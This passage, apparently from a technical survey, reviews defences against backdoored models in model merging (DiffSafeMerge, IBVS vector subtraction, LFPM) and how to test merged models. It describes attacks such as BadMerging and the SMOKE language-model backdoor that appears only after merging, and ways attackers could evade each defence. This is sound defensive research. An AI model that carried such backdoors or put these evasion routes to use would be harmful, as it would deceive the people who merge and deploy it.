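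The benign baseline suggests that clipping does reduce prompt injection, which they describe as largely unaffected. Even a clean merge follows about a third of the injected instructions, so the attack had added only about 15 percentage points, and the strictest threshold removed roughly four-fifths of that increase. System prompt extraction is a much better example of an attack that survives clipping.

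Comparing directions did not identify the malicious model in the jailbreaking experiment. Its task vector had an average cosine distance of 0.9634 from the others, while the averages for the benign vectors ranged from 0.9625 to 0.9798. A distance of 1 means a right angle, so all the vectors were nearly unrelated, and the malicious one was slightly closer to the rest than most benign ones were. A rule that rejected the most distant vector would have removed a benign model. Grouping the vectors into malicious and benign gave a silhouette score of 0.02, where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, so FLAME's clustering step could hardly have separated them.

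### Probing each source's blocks

Comparing weights fails here because clean models also differ in their weights. DiffSafeMerge, introduced by Zhang, Guo and colleagues in August 2026, compares the effects of the weights instead. It is designed for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image. A backdoored model generates ordinary images unless someone adds the trigger to the starting noise, in which case it generates the attacker's chosen image.

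The intended user is an automated service that merges models from public repositories. It has a trusted base model, coefficients it chose in advance, and a handful of clean, unlabelled images, but it does not know whether any source is malicious. Zhang, Guo and colleagues also assume that the service cannot reject a source on suspicion, retrain it, or spend time reconstructing triggers. These restrictions rule out some simpler defences, so a defender who can drop a model should consider doing that first.

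DiffSafeMerge forms the task vectors and divides the network into groups of layers, or blocks. It then removes one source's contribution to one block and measures how the merged model's predictions change, on two versions of the same input:

- The clean version is an ordinary image with ordinary noise.
- The stressed version has slightly different noise, altered by extra noise, a patch, an overlay or a texture. Each alteration is 10% as large as the original noise, and none uses any knowledge of the real trigger.

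Let ε(x) be the full merge's prediction on input x, and ε₋(x) the prediction without the block. For a clean input x and a stressed input x̃, the method computes

$$d=\epsilon(x)-\epsilon_{-}(x), \qquad e=\big[\epsilon(\tilde x)-\epsilon_{-}(\tilde x)\big]-d$$

The clean response d shows what the block normally does. The stress residual e shows what it does in addition when the input is unusual. The amplification is

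$$A=\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\text{MSE}(e)}{\text{MSE}(d)}\Big)$$

where MSE is the mean of the squared entries. Suppose removing a block changes a prediction by 0.2 on a clean input and by 0.9 on a stressed one. The residual is 0.7 and the amplification is 2.58. If the stressed change were only 0.3, the amplification would be 0.22. The method repeats this at several denoising steps and takes a low value from the results, so that one spike cannot make a block look suspicious.

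Strong amplification alone could be harmless, since some useful blocks are also sensitive to noise. DiffSafeMerge therefore repeats the test with different merge proportions (25:75, 50:50 and 75:25 for two sources) and measures the stability S, which is high if the residual points in the same direction at different proportions. It also measures the clean cost of removal U, the amount by which removing the block increases the error on clean inputs. Leaving out the steps that put the values on a common scale, the risk score is

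$$r=A\,S\,(1-U)$$

so a block looks most suspicious if it reacts strongly and consistently to stress but does little for ordinary images. Zhang, Guo and colleagues present this as a working hypothesis about backdoors. Nothing in the formula refers to a trigger or a target.

The method then converts the scores into risk values between 0 and 1 by comparing the blocks with one another. If a source has one very suspicious block, all its blocks get a minimum risk, even those that look normal.

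These values are relative, so unless all the scores are practically zero, the most suspicious source gets a risk of at least 0.7 in every block, even if every source is clean. Without an attack, DiffSafeMerge would therefore usually shrink at least one clean source heavily, unless this raised the clean loss too much.

### Shrinking without renormalising

The risk a of source i in block g lowers its coefficient from the intended value α:

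$$c_{i,g}=\alpha_i\,(1-\eta\,a_{i,g})$$

All blocks use the same strength η, and the coefficients in any block can change by at most 0.85 in total. DiffSafeMerge tries strengths of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and keeps the largest that raises the error on the clean images by no more than 2%.

Most averaging methods would now renormalise the coefficients so that they add up to 1 again. DiffSafeMerge leaves them as they are, so the base model gets the remaining weight. The table shows the difference for two sources, A and B, whose coefficients both start at 0.5, with η = 1.

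| Risk of A and B | Coefficients without renormalising | Coefficients after renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.8 | 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.83 and 0.17 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

In the first row, renormalising gives A the weight that B lost. This is harmless if A is clean, but if A has an undetected backdoor, the defence has raised A's coefficient from 0.50 to 0.83. In the second row, both sources look equally suspicious, and renormalising cancels the defence. In an experiment with two backdoored sources, the ASR was 0% without renormalising and 100% with it.

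The drawback of not renormalising the coefficients is a loss of skill. With coefficients of 0.15 for A and 0.15 for B, the merged model is 70% base model. If A and B were clean models for the same task, renormalising would have kept their shared skill at full strength. Leaving the coefficients alone makes sense when the defender trusts the base model more than any of the sources and the base can already do most of the task.

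### Results on image generators

Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested four attacks: BadDiffusion, UIBDiffusion, VillanDiffusion and a version of BadMerging. They merged pairs of models trained on CIFAR-10 or on CelebA-HQ, a dataset of faces, and gave each model a coefficient of 0.5. In some merges one model was clean, and in others both had backdoors, one with a picture of a hat as its target and the other with a picture of a cat. They counted an attack as successful if the generated image was almost identical to the target.

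The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images. Lower values are better. The table gives the worst ASR in any merge, in percent, and the average FID.

| Method | CIFAR-10, worst ASR | CIFAR-10, FID | CelebA-HQ, worst ASR | CelebA-HQ, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100 | 143.6 | 48.0 | 152.8 |
| Distilling both models into one | 99.5 | 51.8 | 0 | 207.8 |
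| Combining predictions at run time | 100 | 53.2 | 100 | 92.7 |
| Averaging, then clean fine-tuning | 92.2 | 56.1 | 14.1 | 94.2 |
| Pruning suspicious neurons | 0 | 243.4 | 0 | 418.0 |
| DiffSafeMerge | 0 | 50.2 | 0 | 166.2 |

Only pruning and DiffSafeMerge removed every backdoor, and pruning ruined the images. On CIFAR-10, DiffSafeMerge also had the best FID. On CelebA-HQ, its images were worse than those from plain averaging and much worse than those from clean fine-tuning, though clean fine-tuning left one backdoor working 14.1% of the time.

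Most of the zeros can't be credited to DiffSafeMerge, because plain averaging also had an ASR of 0% in 10 of the 14 merges. Dilution with a single partner had therefore removed almost every backdoor that its attacker had not designed for merging. In one of the other four merges, averaging had an ASR of only 0.2%. The other three all used BadMerging, and Zhang, Guo and colleagues had tuned their settings on two of them. The only evidence that DiffSafeMerge can remove a strong backdoor on new cases is therefore one merge, in which the ASR fell from 48.0% to 0%.

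The two tuning cases are also odd examples of a hidden backdoor, because plain averaging produced models so visibly broken that anyone who looked at a few samples would have rejected them. Their FID, measured on images generated without the trigger, was above 429, compared with 46 to 49 for the other CIFAR-10 merges.

DiffSafeMerge can also worsen image quality when there is nothing to remove. In one CelebA-HQ merge with VillanDiffusion, plain averaging already gave an ASR of 0% with an FID of 248.4, but DiffSafeMerge raised the FID to 339.8. This result passed the clean-loss check, so a 2% limit on the denoising error does not guarantee good images.

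### How much the score contributes

Several controls test whether the risk score is necessary. They use one of the tuning cases, a CIFAR-10 merge of two BadMerging models, where plain averaging had an ASR of 100%.

| Version | ASR (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DiffSafeMerge | 0 | 57.1 |
| Strength fixed at 0.5 | 100 | 253.0 |
| Strength fixed at 0.75 | 0.7 | 93.1 |
| All blocks shrunk equally | 0 | 51.7 |
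| Random blocks shrunk | 0 | 56.0–94.6 |
| Base model alone | 0 | 52.4 |
| No minimum risk for a suspicious source | 97.9 | 406.7 |
| No stability measure | 0 | 49.7 |
| No clean cost of removal | 0 | 48.5 |
| 16 clean images instead of 8 | 100 | 130.9 |
| Overlay and texture probes only | 100 | 268.0 |

The ASR stayed at 100% up to a shrinking strength of 0.5 and then collapsed, which fits the threshold behaviour of backdoors in other merges. Where to shrink mattered much less than how strongly, since shrinking every block equally worked as well as using the score and gave better images. Zhang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show that their score is the only way to reach an ASR of 0%.

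The base model did well in this test because it could already generate CIFAR-10 images. In a merge of two clean models, the FID was 50.9 for the base alone, 50.4 for plain averaging and 51.2 for DiffSafeMerge. The sources had almost nothing to add, so shrinking their updates did little harm. Zhang, Guo and colleagues point out that returning the base model discards the sources' updates, so it is not a real merge. But this test cannot show whether DiffSafeMerge preserves a skill that only one source has, which is what most people merge models for.

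Doubling the number of clean images made the defence fail, which is also worrying because a defender would expect more data to help. This was a single case, but it suggests that the settings do not transfer reliably, and the defender has no triggered images to test for a failure.

An attacker who knew the risk score and trained against it still had an ASR of 0%, and the FID rose only from 49.6 to 52.5. This is encouraging, but the reported comparison does not show how well the adapted attack worked under plain averaging, so the attack may have been weak. Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe the method as mitigation and do not claim it certifies a model as clean.

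### Choosing between weights and responses

| | Comparing task vectors | DiffSafeMerge |
|---|---|---|
| Sources needed | At least three for a median, five for the original Krum | Two |
| Limit on malicious sources | Fewer than half, or stricter | None, provided the base model is clean |
| Clean data | None | 4 to 8 unlabelled images |
| Computing time | Little, since no model has to run | 16 minutes on a graphics processor, on average |
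| Suitable merges | Models for the same task | Image generators whose base model is already capable |
| Tests on one-off merges | Clipping and clustering for language models | 14 merges of two diffusion models |

A defender with five or more models for one task can try a median or a clipping limit alongside the plain average with little extra compute, although nobody has shown that either stops a backdoor in this setting. If there are only two models and their origin is unknown, the defender cannot determine which one to distrust by comparing their task vectors.

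An attacker can evade the comparison rules by keeping the malicious update similar to the honest ones, or by supplying enough similar updates to look like the majority. To evade DiffSafeMerge, the backdoor must either not respond to the artificial probes or sit in blocks that ordinary images also need. Those blocks get a lower risk score because removing them worsens performance on clean images. The failure with overlay and texture probes shows that the method depends heavily on choosing suitable probes.

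Neither approach can remove a weakness in the base model, and DiffSafeMerge's shrinking moves the merged model closer to that base. Even setting the malicious model's coefficient to zero may leave an attack that uses an inherent trigger, such as BadMerging, almost as effective as before.

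## Adding or subtracting a corrective update

A defender can train a new update and apply it to the finished merge instead of masking or shrinking the source models' updates. In October 2025, Pawlak and colleagues proposed subtracting the vector of a harmless backdoor that the defender plants in a separate model. In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed training a model to resist backdoors and merging it in. Neither method requires the defender to know which source is malicious, or whether any of them is, but both need data and training.

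### Backdoors as vectors

Since a backdoor vector b is the difference between a backdoored model and a clean one for the same task, adding it to the clean model installs the backdoor, and subtracting it from the backdoored model removes it:

$$\theta_{\text{clean}} + b = \theta_{\text{backdoored}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - b = \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

This is true by definition but does not help a defender on its own, because anyone who can compute b already has a clean model for the task and could use that instead. Subtraction works as a defence only if the defender can make a different backdoor whose vector points in roughly the same direction as the attacker's.

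Pawlak and colleagues tested this by measuring cosine similarities between vectors from CLIP models.

| Vectors compared | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes | TinyImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vectors for the same task | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Two BadMerging backdoor vectors | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Two BadNets backdoor vectors | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| A BadMerging and a BadNets backdoor vector | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

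The last row matters most to a defender. A BadMerging vector resembles a BadNets vector more than two BadNets vectors resemble each other, so a simple backdoor may work in place of a sophisticated one.

However, part of the similarity could come from how these vectors are built. Suppose we train three clean models on the same data, so that they differ only by random variation of equal size, and subtract the third from each of the other two. The two differences have a similarity of about 0.5, even without a backdoor, because both contain the third model's variation. If the backdoor vectors in the table also share a clean model, the BadNets figures show no common backdoor structure. The BadMerging figures would still be too high for this to explain.

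Transfer between attacks is better evidence because it measures behaviour. Pawlak and colleagues found that one attack's vector strengthens another attack's trigger, but less so when the attacks have different target classes or tasks. On the larger ViT-L/14 model, transfer was strongest between attacks that differed only in trigger position. Changing the seed reduced transfer more on this model than on the smaller one.

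Transfer can also work in only one direction. Adding a small multiple of a BadNets vector raised BadMerging's ASR, but adding a BadMerging vector did not raise BadNets's. Similarly, the vector for a trigger covering 0.5% of the image strengthened an attack with a 1% trigger much more than the 1% vector strengthened the 0.5% attack. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference, and a high similarity does not prove that subtraction will work. The direction that works is the useful one, because if adding a BadNets vector strengthens BadMerging, subtracting it should weaken BadMerging.

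### Subtracting a harmless backdoor

Injection BV Subtraction (IBVS) puts this into practice:

1. Fine-tune the base model on any dataset, with a harmless trigger such as a white square.
2. Fine-tune the base model on the same dataset without the trigger.
3. Subtract the clean model's weights from the triggered model's weights to get a vector v.
4. Subtract v, multiplied by a scale λ, from the merged model.

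$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{merged}} - \lambda v, \qquad v = \theta_{\text{square}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

Suppose the attacker's backdoor vector is (1, 0) and the defender's is (0.6, 0.8), so both have length 1 and their similarity is 0.6. An average of ten models contains a tenth of the attacker's vector, (0.1, 0). Subtracting a tenth of the defender's vector leaves (0.04, −0.08). This removes 60% of the backdoor but adds a change of −0.08 in an unrelated direction. To cancel the backdoor completely, the defender must subtract 0.17 of their vector, which increases the unrelated change to −0.13. This change is larger than the original backdoor component of 0.1 and may damage something useful.

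Pawlak and colleagues tested IBVS on merges of ten models for the same task, one of which carried a BadMerging backdoor. They used two harmless triggers, a white square and the pattern from BadNets. All figures are percentages.

| Vector subtracted | CIFAR-100 ASR | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet ASR | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 89.7 | 84.0 | 85.9 |
| White square, scale 0.1 | 25.6 | 89.8 | 78.8 | 85.9 |
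| White square, scale 0.3 | 20.7 | 89.6 | 66.8 | 85.5 |
| BadNets pattern, scale 0.1 | 23.6 | 89.8 | 78.6 | 85.9 |
| BadNets pattern, scale 0.3 | 16.6 | 89.6 | 65.3 | 85.6 |
| Scale 0.5, trigger unspecified | 11.1 | 89.1 | 50.7 | 85.2 |

A scale of 0.5 lowered the ASR by 16 points on CIFAR-100 and 33 points on ImageNet, and reduced accuracy by about 0.7 points. Going from six models to ten lowered BadMerging's ASR on ImageNet by only 13 points. Subtraction is therefore worthwhile for a defender who has no more models to merge. The results varied a lot between runs, though, and the ImageNet figure of 50.7% has a standard deviation of 17 points.

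The toy calculation suggests that subtraction should have done better. With a measured similarity of 0.50 and vectors of equal length, a scale of 0.2 would cancel a tenth of the attacker's vector, yet the ASR on CIFAR-100 was still 16.6% at a scale of 0.3. BadMerging's trigger also exploits the base model, which cancelling the attacker's update does not fix. Some of the measured similarity may also be unrelated to triggers.

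Subtraction was much less effective against Sparse Backdoor Vectors, which combine several backdoors into a stronger one. At a scale of 0.5, it lowered the ASR on CIFAR-100 from 55.1% to 26.2% with two combined backdoors, and from 92.0% to 64.9% with four. On ImageNet, the ASR with four fell only from 99.9% to 99.1%. An attack this far above the threshold can lose much of its strength and still work on nearly every image. The published results after defence are identical for four and five backdoors, which is probably a copying error.

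The evidence that IBVS works on other networks is mixed, although the appendix to *Backdoor Vectors* describes it as generalising well. On ViT-L/14, ordinary BadMerging had an ASR below 0.3% before the defence, so there was almost nothing to remove. When five backdoors were combined, subtraction lowered the ASR from 32.2% to 1.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 94.1% to 56.8% on ImageNet. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional image model, it lowered the ASR of the same attack from 100% to 97.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 99.99% to 73.0% on ImageNet.

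### Multi-task merges, and the claim to need no assumptions

Pawlak and colleagues report IBVS results only for single-task merges. Zhu and colleagues tested IBVS on merges of six models, each for a different task. They built the vector by training on ImageNet with a white square and set the scale to 2.0, four times the highest value in the original tests. The table shows three combinations of tasks. The attacker's target is Cars in the first two and CIFAR-10 in the third. All figures are percentages, and accuracy is the average over the six tasks.

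| Attack and merge | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, first combination | 98.4 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 42.9 |
| BadMerging, second combination | 94.9 | 69.5 | 71.9 | 60.0 |
| BadMerging, third combination | 100 | 32.9 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
| BadMerging, first combination, ViT-L/14 | 85.0 | 90.3 | 65.0 | 58.7 |
| LoBAM, first combination | 86.1 | 8.6 | 58.4 | 38.8 |
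| LoBAM, second combination | 92.7 | 19.9 | 65.4 | 62.3 |
| LoBAM, third combination | 99.8 | 9.1 | 69.1 | 63.0 |

Subtraction worked much better against LoBAM, where both the attacker and the defender trained with LoRA, possibly because LoRA's small matrices leave fewer directions in which two backdoors can differ. Against BadMerging, the attack still succeeded on a third to two-thirds of images on the smaller model, and the merged model lost 12 to 21 points of accuracy. On ViT-L/14, subtraction made the attack slightly more successful.

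These losses show how hard it is to choose the scale, though they do not show that IBVS would be as damaging at its original scales. Zhu and colleagues say they chose 2.0 by tuning, as a good balance between accuracy and removing the backdoor, but a defender who does not know the trigger can measure only accuracy. At scales up to 0.5, accuracy hardly changes, so the defender cannot use it to tell whether the backdoor is gone.

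This is one reason to doubt the description of IBVS as "assumption-free" in the abstract of *Backdoor Vectors*. Although the defender does not need the attacker's data, target class or trigger, the method assumes that the attacker's backdoor resembles the defender's in the weights that make the trigger work. The published tests cover only BadMerging and its strengthened versions, for which this resemblance is fairly likely. They leave out the strengthened form of BadNets, even though BadNets vectors were the least similar to one another. They also leave out an attacker who knows about the defence and designs a backdoor unlike one triggered by a white square.

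IBVS is also supposed to work with a vector trained on any dataset. This conflicts somewhat with the transfer measurements, which showed weaker effects between tasks and between target classes. A defender who does not know the target class will usually pick a different one, and so will usually get the weaker effect. In their limitations section, Pawlak and colleagues more modestly call IBVS a simple baseline with minimal assumptions, which seems fair.

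Knowing the trigger allows a more precise correction. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) found that CLIP's knowledge of a trigger is separate enough from its ordinary knowledge that vector arithmetic can remove it. The method needs about a hundredth as much data as existing clean-data defences for CLIP. If the trigger is unknown, the defender must first reconstruct it with another method. IBVS avoids this step by using a guessed direction, and its results depend on how good the guess is.

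### Merging in a model trained to resist backdoors

Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, treats resistance to backdoors as one more task. The defender trains an anti-backdoor model with task vector τ_anti and combines it with the merged task vector τ_m:

$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{base}} + (1-\alpha)\,\tau_m + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{anti}}$$

This is the same as averaging the two models with weights 1 − α and α. At α = 0 the merge is unchanged, and at α = 1 the defender deploys only the anti-backdoor model.

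The defender needs a "shadow dataset" of labelled images, which do not have to come from any of the merged tasks. Zhu and colleagues used 10,000 images from ImageNet. Because the defender does not have the trigger, the first stage of LFPM uses these images to find a substitute.

It starts with the features that the merged model computes just before its prediction, which are 512 numbers for each image. A learned projection splits them into a large part that is sufficient to classify the image and a small, 16-dimensional part that is as useless for classification as possible. Zhu and colleagues expect an attack's changes to show up in the small part.

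The method then learns a visual prompt, a short set of vectors that enters the network together with the image. Three conditions shape it:

- The prompt should barely change the large, useful part of the features in the pre-trained model, so that the image keeps its meaning.
- It should strongly change the small part in the merged model, because triggers have a large effect on a backdoored model.
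- It should move different images towards the same point in the small part, because the features of triggered images tend to cluster.

The argument for the split is somewhat loose. Zhu and colleagues prove that a feature change that leaves the predictions intact must be at right angles to every direction the final linear layer uses. But such a change could not produce the attacker's target class through that layer either. The learned split is only approximate, so it may still capture something useful, but the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

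The second stage trains the anti-backdoor model:

1. Fine-tune the base model on the shadow images, with and without the prompt, using the correct labels.
2. Merge the result with the suspect merged model, so that training continues from a model that has some of its skills.
3. Run both models on prompted images and mix their features in the proportions 1 − α and α.
4. Adjust the prompt slightly to make the mixture's predictions as wrong as possible.
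5. Update the anti-backdoor model to make them correct again, while keeping it accurate on ordinary images. Repeat steps 3 to 5.

Without step 2, a high α would discard most of what the merged model had learned. If that step uses an equal average, the anti-backdoor model starts with half of the merged update. A final merge with α = 0.8 then contains 20% of that update directly and another 40% through the anti-backdoor model, not counting any changes during training.

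Defense-Aware Merging adjusts its mask to make the model confident on perturbed images, whether or not its predictions are correct. Step 5 avoids this problem because LFPM uses labeled images, so its objective directly rewards correct predictions.

The updates in step 5 also include a tenth of the gradient from the suspect model. The loss is summed over several values of α between 0.9 and 1, so that the defence does not depend on a single proportion.

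### How far the linear approximation holds

Step 3 mixes features instead of weights, so the defender does not have to build a new merged model at every training step. This is accurate only to the extent that averaging weights also averages features. Zhu and colleagues derive a bound on the error.

Imagine moving in a straight line from the merged model to the anti-backdoor model, and let δ be the difference between their weights. If the curvature of a feature never exceeds C, its second derivative along this line is at most C‖δ‖². A curve whose second derivative is at most c can depart from the straight line between its endpoints by at most α(1 − α)c/2, and a parabola reaches this limit. The error Δ(α) therefore satisfies

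$$\|\Delta(\alpha)\| \le \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,C\,\|\delta\|^2}{2}$$

At the end of training, Zhu and colleagues measured a squared distance of 6.85 and a curvature of 0.22. With α = 0.5, these values give 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.22 × 6.85 / 2, or about 0.19. With α = 0.8 the result is 0.12, and with α = 0.9 it is 0.07.

Under the formula, the possible error is smallest when α is near 0 or 1. A value near 0 leaves the backdoored merge almost unchanged, so the practical choice is a value near 1. Long fine-tuning is a problem because doubling the distance between the models quadruples the possible error, though training can compensate by reducing the curvature. During LFPM's training, the squared distance grew about twentyfold, from 0.33 to 6.85, while the measured curvature fell from 5.47 to 0.22. If the curvature had stayed at 5.47, the limit on the error at α = 0.5 would have been 4.7.

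These numbers illustrate the formula but guarantee nothing, because the formula needs the highest curvature of the features anywhere on the line, while the measured figure is an average for the training loss at the anti-backdoor end. The same calculation gives 0.23 before training, so by this measure the approximation should have been slightly better afterwards. A direct test found the opposite, with mixing weights matching mixing features along the whole line before the main training but only for α between about 0.6 and 1 afterwards.

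Zhu and colleagues used α = 0.8 against LoBAM but 0.5 against BadMerging. At 0.5, the formula allows the largest error and their own test no longer supports the approximation, so the theory alone cannot explain the good results there. Even a low error would not guarantee a low ASR, because the formula describes how features mix, not what the model predicts from them.

### Results with full fine-tuning and LoRA

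The main comparison uses six-task merges in which the CIFAR-100 model is malicious and the target class belongs to Cars. The attack is BadMerging for full fine-tuning and LoBAM for LoRA. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, and PAM is a related method that computes gradients at points between the initial and current models. "Other tasks" is the share of predictions on the remaining five tasks that the trigger changes. Accuracy is averaged over the six tasks, and all figures are percentages.

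| Method | BadMerging: accuracy | ASR | Other tasks | LoBAM: accuracy | ASR | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 83.2 | 79.3 | 55.6 | 81.0 | 54.3 | 40.0 |
| Merge without defence | 63.6 | 98.4 | 69.6 | 58.4 | 86.1 | 59.0 |
| IBVS | 42.9 | 64.2 | 58.5 | 38.8 | 8.6 | 52.7 |
| SAU | 47.0 | 63.0 | 63.9 | 49.2 | 7.3 | 66.7 |
| SAM | 40.6 | 10.0 | 31.2 | 53.7 | 3.2 | 25.2 |
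| PAM | 46.7 | 4.4 | 22.0 | 52.2 | 3.1 | 24.3 |
| LFPM | 58.7 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 54.5 | 3.8 | 26.7 |

In the first row, BadMerging's trigger already misled the clean Cars model on 79.3% of images, so even removing the malicious model's entire contribution would probably leave a high ASR. LFPM still lowered the ASR to 0.5% because it trains the network to classify disturbed images correctly, which also repairs the weakness inherited from the base model.

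LFPM was clearly the best defence under full fine-tuning. With LoRA, it did about as well as SAM and PAM, with slightly higher accuracy but also a slightly higher ASR.

Zhu and colleagues used the prompted images from LFPM's first stage with SAM and PAM, and training on these images was enough to bring the attack success rate down to 10% or less with either method. The main advantage of LFPM's second stage against BadMerging was therefore that it kept 12 to 18 points more accuracy.

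The average accuracy loss of five points under BadMerging varied widely between tasks. LFPM barely changed accuracy on pets, scenes and CIFAR-100, but lowered it from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs. This may be because ImageNet consists mostly of ordinary photographs, so training on it preserves accuracy mainly on similar images. A developer who needs the satellite model would probably do better to include some satellite images in the shadow dataset, although the experiments did not test this.

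Results were similar in other merges. The ASR was at most 1.2% when the original merge used plain averaging, TIES or DELLA, and 0.9% on ViT-L/14. It was about 10% in the merges that targeted CIFAR-10, the same as for a clean CIFAR-10 model. The target class there was "automobile", one of ten, so the count probably includes pictures of cars. In a merge with two malicious models, LFPM lowered the average ASR over the two target tasks from 91.9% to 5.3%, and most of what remained came from CIFAR-10.

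Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how LFPM works and makes the backdoor's features harder to separate from ordinary ones. The ASR rose from 0.5% to 2.4% with LFPM, from 4.4% to 18.1% with PAM, and from 10.0% to 32.3% with SAM. The same attack reached 99.96% without a defence, so this is stronger evidence than most merging defences have, but it comes from a single adapted attack designed by the people who proposed the defence.

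### Which parts of the method matter

The ablation removes one part of LFPM at a time, again with BadMerging. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Accuracy | ASR | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 58.7 | 1.1 | 14.8 |
| No split of the features | 55.2 | 3.9 | 20.4 |
| No worst-case adjustment of the prompt | 57.3 | 1.4 | 20.1 |
| No suspect-model gradient or range of α | 61.6 | 39.9 | 37.1 |

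Most of the protection depends on the suspect model's gradient and the range of α, which the experiment removes together. Without them, the ASR was 39.9%, although the merge still halved the original update and the training still used prompted images. This version was also the most accurate, so the protection lowers accuracy by about three points. Splitting the features mainly preserves accuracy, as intended. The complete method had a slightly higher ASR here than in the main comparison and changed 14.8% of predictions on other tasks, compared with 9.9% there, so differences of a few points between versions may be due to chance.

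### Data, time and reuse

Zhu and colleagues measured the following costs:

| Method | Total time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| IBVS | 3.7 hours | 5.1 GB |
| SAU | 22 minutes | 8.6 GB |
| SAM | 18 minutes | 4.5 GB |
| PAM | 14 minutes | 5.1 GB |
| LFPM | 19 minutes | 10.9 GB |

IBVS seems slow for a method that Pawlak and colleagues call lightweight. Training one clean and one backdoored model takes nearly all the time, and the subtraction itself takes almost none. The defender can reuse the resulting vector for every merge from the same base model, whereas LFPM has to train a new anti-backdoor model for each suspect merge. IBVS might therefore take less time overall for someone who checks many merges, but it is a much weaker defence against BadMerging.

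For a multi-task merge of CLIP models, LFPM is the better choice if the defender has labelled images and a suitable GPU. There is no comparable evidence for either method on language models, since these experiments use visual prompts and triggers.

Downloading a ready-made corrective vector saves training time but adds another untrusted ingredient. *BadTV* (2026) describes a backdoor for task vectors that works whether the user adds or subtracts the vector. A defender should therefore train the corrective update from a trusted base model instead of taking one from a public repository.

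## Testing the merged model and combining defences

Most defences for merging have a setting that the defender must choose, such as the number of partners, a clipping threshold or the scale of a subtracted vector. To choose it well, the defender needs to know how much of the backdoor is left, and accuracy is a poor measure of that, even when checked task by task. Zhang, Chi and colleagues compare merges with and without a BadMerging model over five merge methods and two sizes of CLIP, and the largest difference in accuracy they list for any task is 1.0 points.

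The defender therefore needs the ASR, but can measure it only for triggers they have, and the attacker's trigger is normally not among them. The best available substitute is to rehearse the merge with planted backdoors:

1. Fine-tune the base model on the suspect's task several times, planting a different kind of backdoor each time, and once more on clean data.
2. Put each of these models in the suspect's place and run the merge exactly as planned, including any later repair or compression.
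3. Measure the ASR of each trigger on every task. The merge with the clean model gives the benign baseline.
4. Measure accuracy on each task separately.
5. Repeat with the other coefficients and sets of partners that the developer might use.

A rehearsal tests the procedure, not the suspect model. It also needs training data, and a lack of data may be why the defender chose merging. A defender without enough data could rehearse on a similar public task instead, with less confidence in the result.

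### Baselines, scoring and averages

Testers should measure the baseline attack success rate (ASR) on a merge of clean models, since merging alone can raise it. They should also try each trigger on every task, because Yang and colleagues describe how a backdoor from one task can affect others.

Testing a merged CLIP model on every current task may still not be enough, because CLIP recognises classes by name. Zhang, Chi and colleagues aimed a backdoor at the class "Acura RL" and assembled four new tasks that each mixed this class with unrelated ones. The ASR was 95.8% to 97.6% across the four tasks, so a developer who later adds a task to the merge has to test again.

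With a language model, the tester should also send the harmful requests without the trigger. Chen, Chen and colleagues used task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1 to merge their SMOKE model, whose backdoor appears only after merging, with one to six others. Merges of two to five models answered at least 95% of the triggered requests and none of the untriggered ones. The merge of seven answered 93.3% with the trigger and 92.5% without it. The triggered rates are almost the same, but the seven-model merge has lost its general tendency to refuse, so removing the backdoor would not make it safe.

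The measured success rate also depends on the scoring method. Chen, Chen and colleagues scored answers by keywords and, as a check, with a language model as judge. For a TIES merge of two Gemma 2 9B models, the success rate without the trigger was 4.2% by keywords and 33.3% by the judge. For a Llama 3.1 8B merge with the trigger, it was 92.5% by keywords and 79.2% by the judge. A tester should use the same scorer for the suspect merge and the clean one, and read some of the answers.

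An average over several tasks can hide a complete failure on one of them. In the merge with two malicious models that Zhu and colleagues tested, the adversarial repair method SAU left an average ASR of 77.3% over the two target tasks. The ASR was 58.5% on Cars but 96.1% on CIFAR-10, up from 94.3% before the repair. Subtracting a backdoor vector (IBVS) left an average accuracy of 50.1%, but accuracy on house numbers was 10.5%, about what guessing among ten digits would give.

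### Coefficients and partner sets

A result for one merge may not apply to a slightly different one. When Chen, Chen and colleagues merged SMOKE with a single partner by task arithmetic, every coefficient from 0.4 to 1.4 left an ASR between 91.7% and 95.8%. Plain averaging with more partners gave a very different picture:

| Models in the average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
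| Coefficient of each | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| ASR with trigger (%) | 91.7 | 87.5 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who tested merges of only two and three models would conclude that averaging hardly helps, while one who tested only a merge of six would think the model harmless. Because of the steep fall between three and four models, a merge can also pass its test and fail later if the developer removes a few of the other models or raises a coefficient.

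For defences that mix in a corrective model, Zhu and colleagues summarise the whole range of proportions in one number:

$$\text{Path-ASR}=\int_0^1 \text{ASR}(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

Here α is the corrective model's share of the mixture. If the ASR is 100% up to α = 0.3 and zero above it, the Path-ASR is 0.3. A constant ASR of 30% gives the same value, even though the first defence stops every attack at α = 0.5 and the second lets 30% of attacks succeed at every α. Path-ASR is useful for comparing defences when nobody knows which proportion a developer will choose, but a developer who has settled on a proportion needs the ASR at that point and slightly to either side of it.

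### What no successes in 200 attempts can prove

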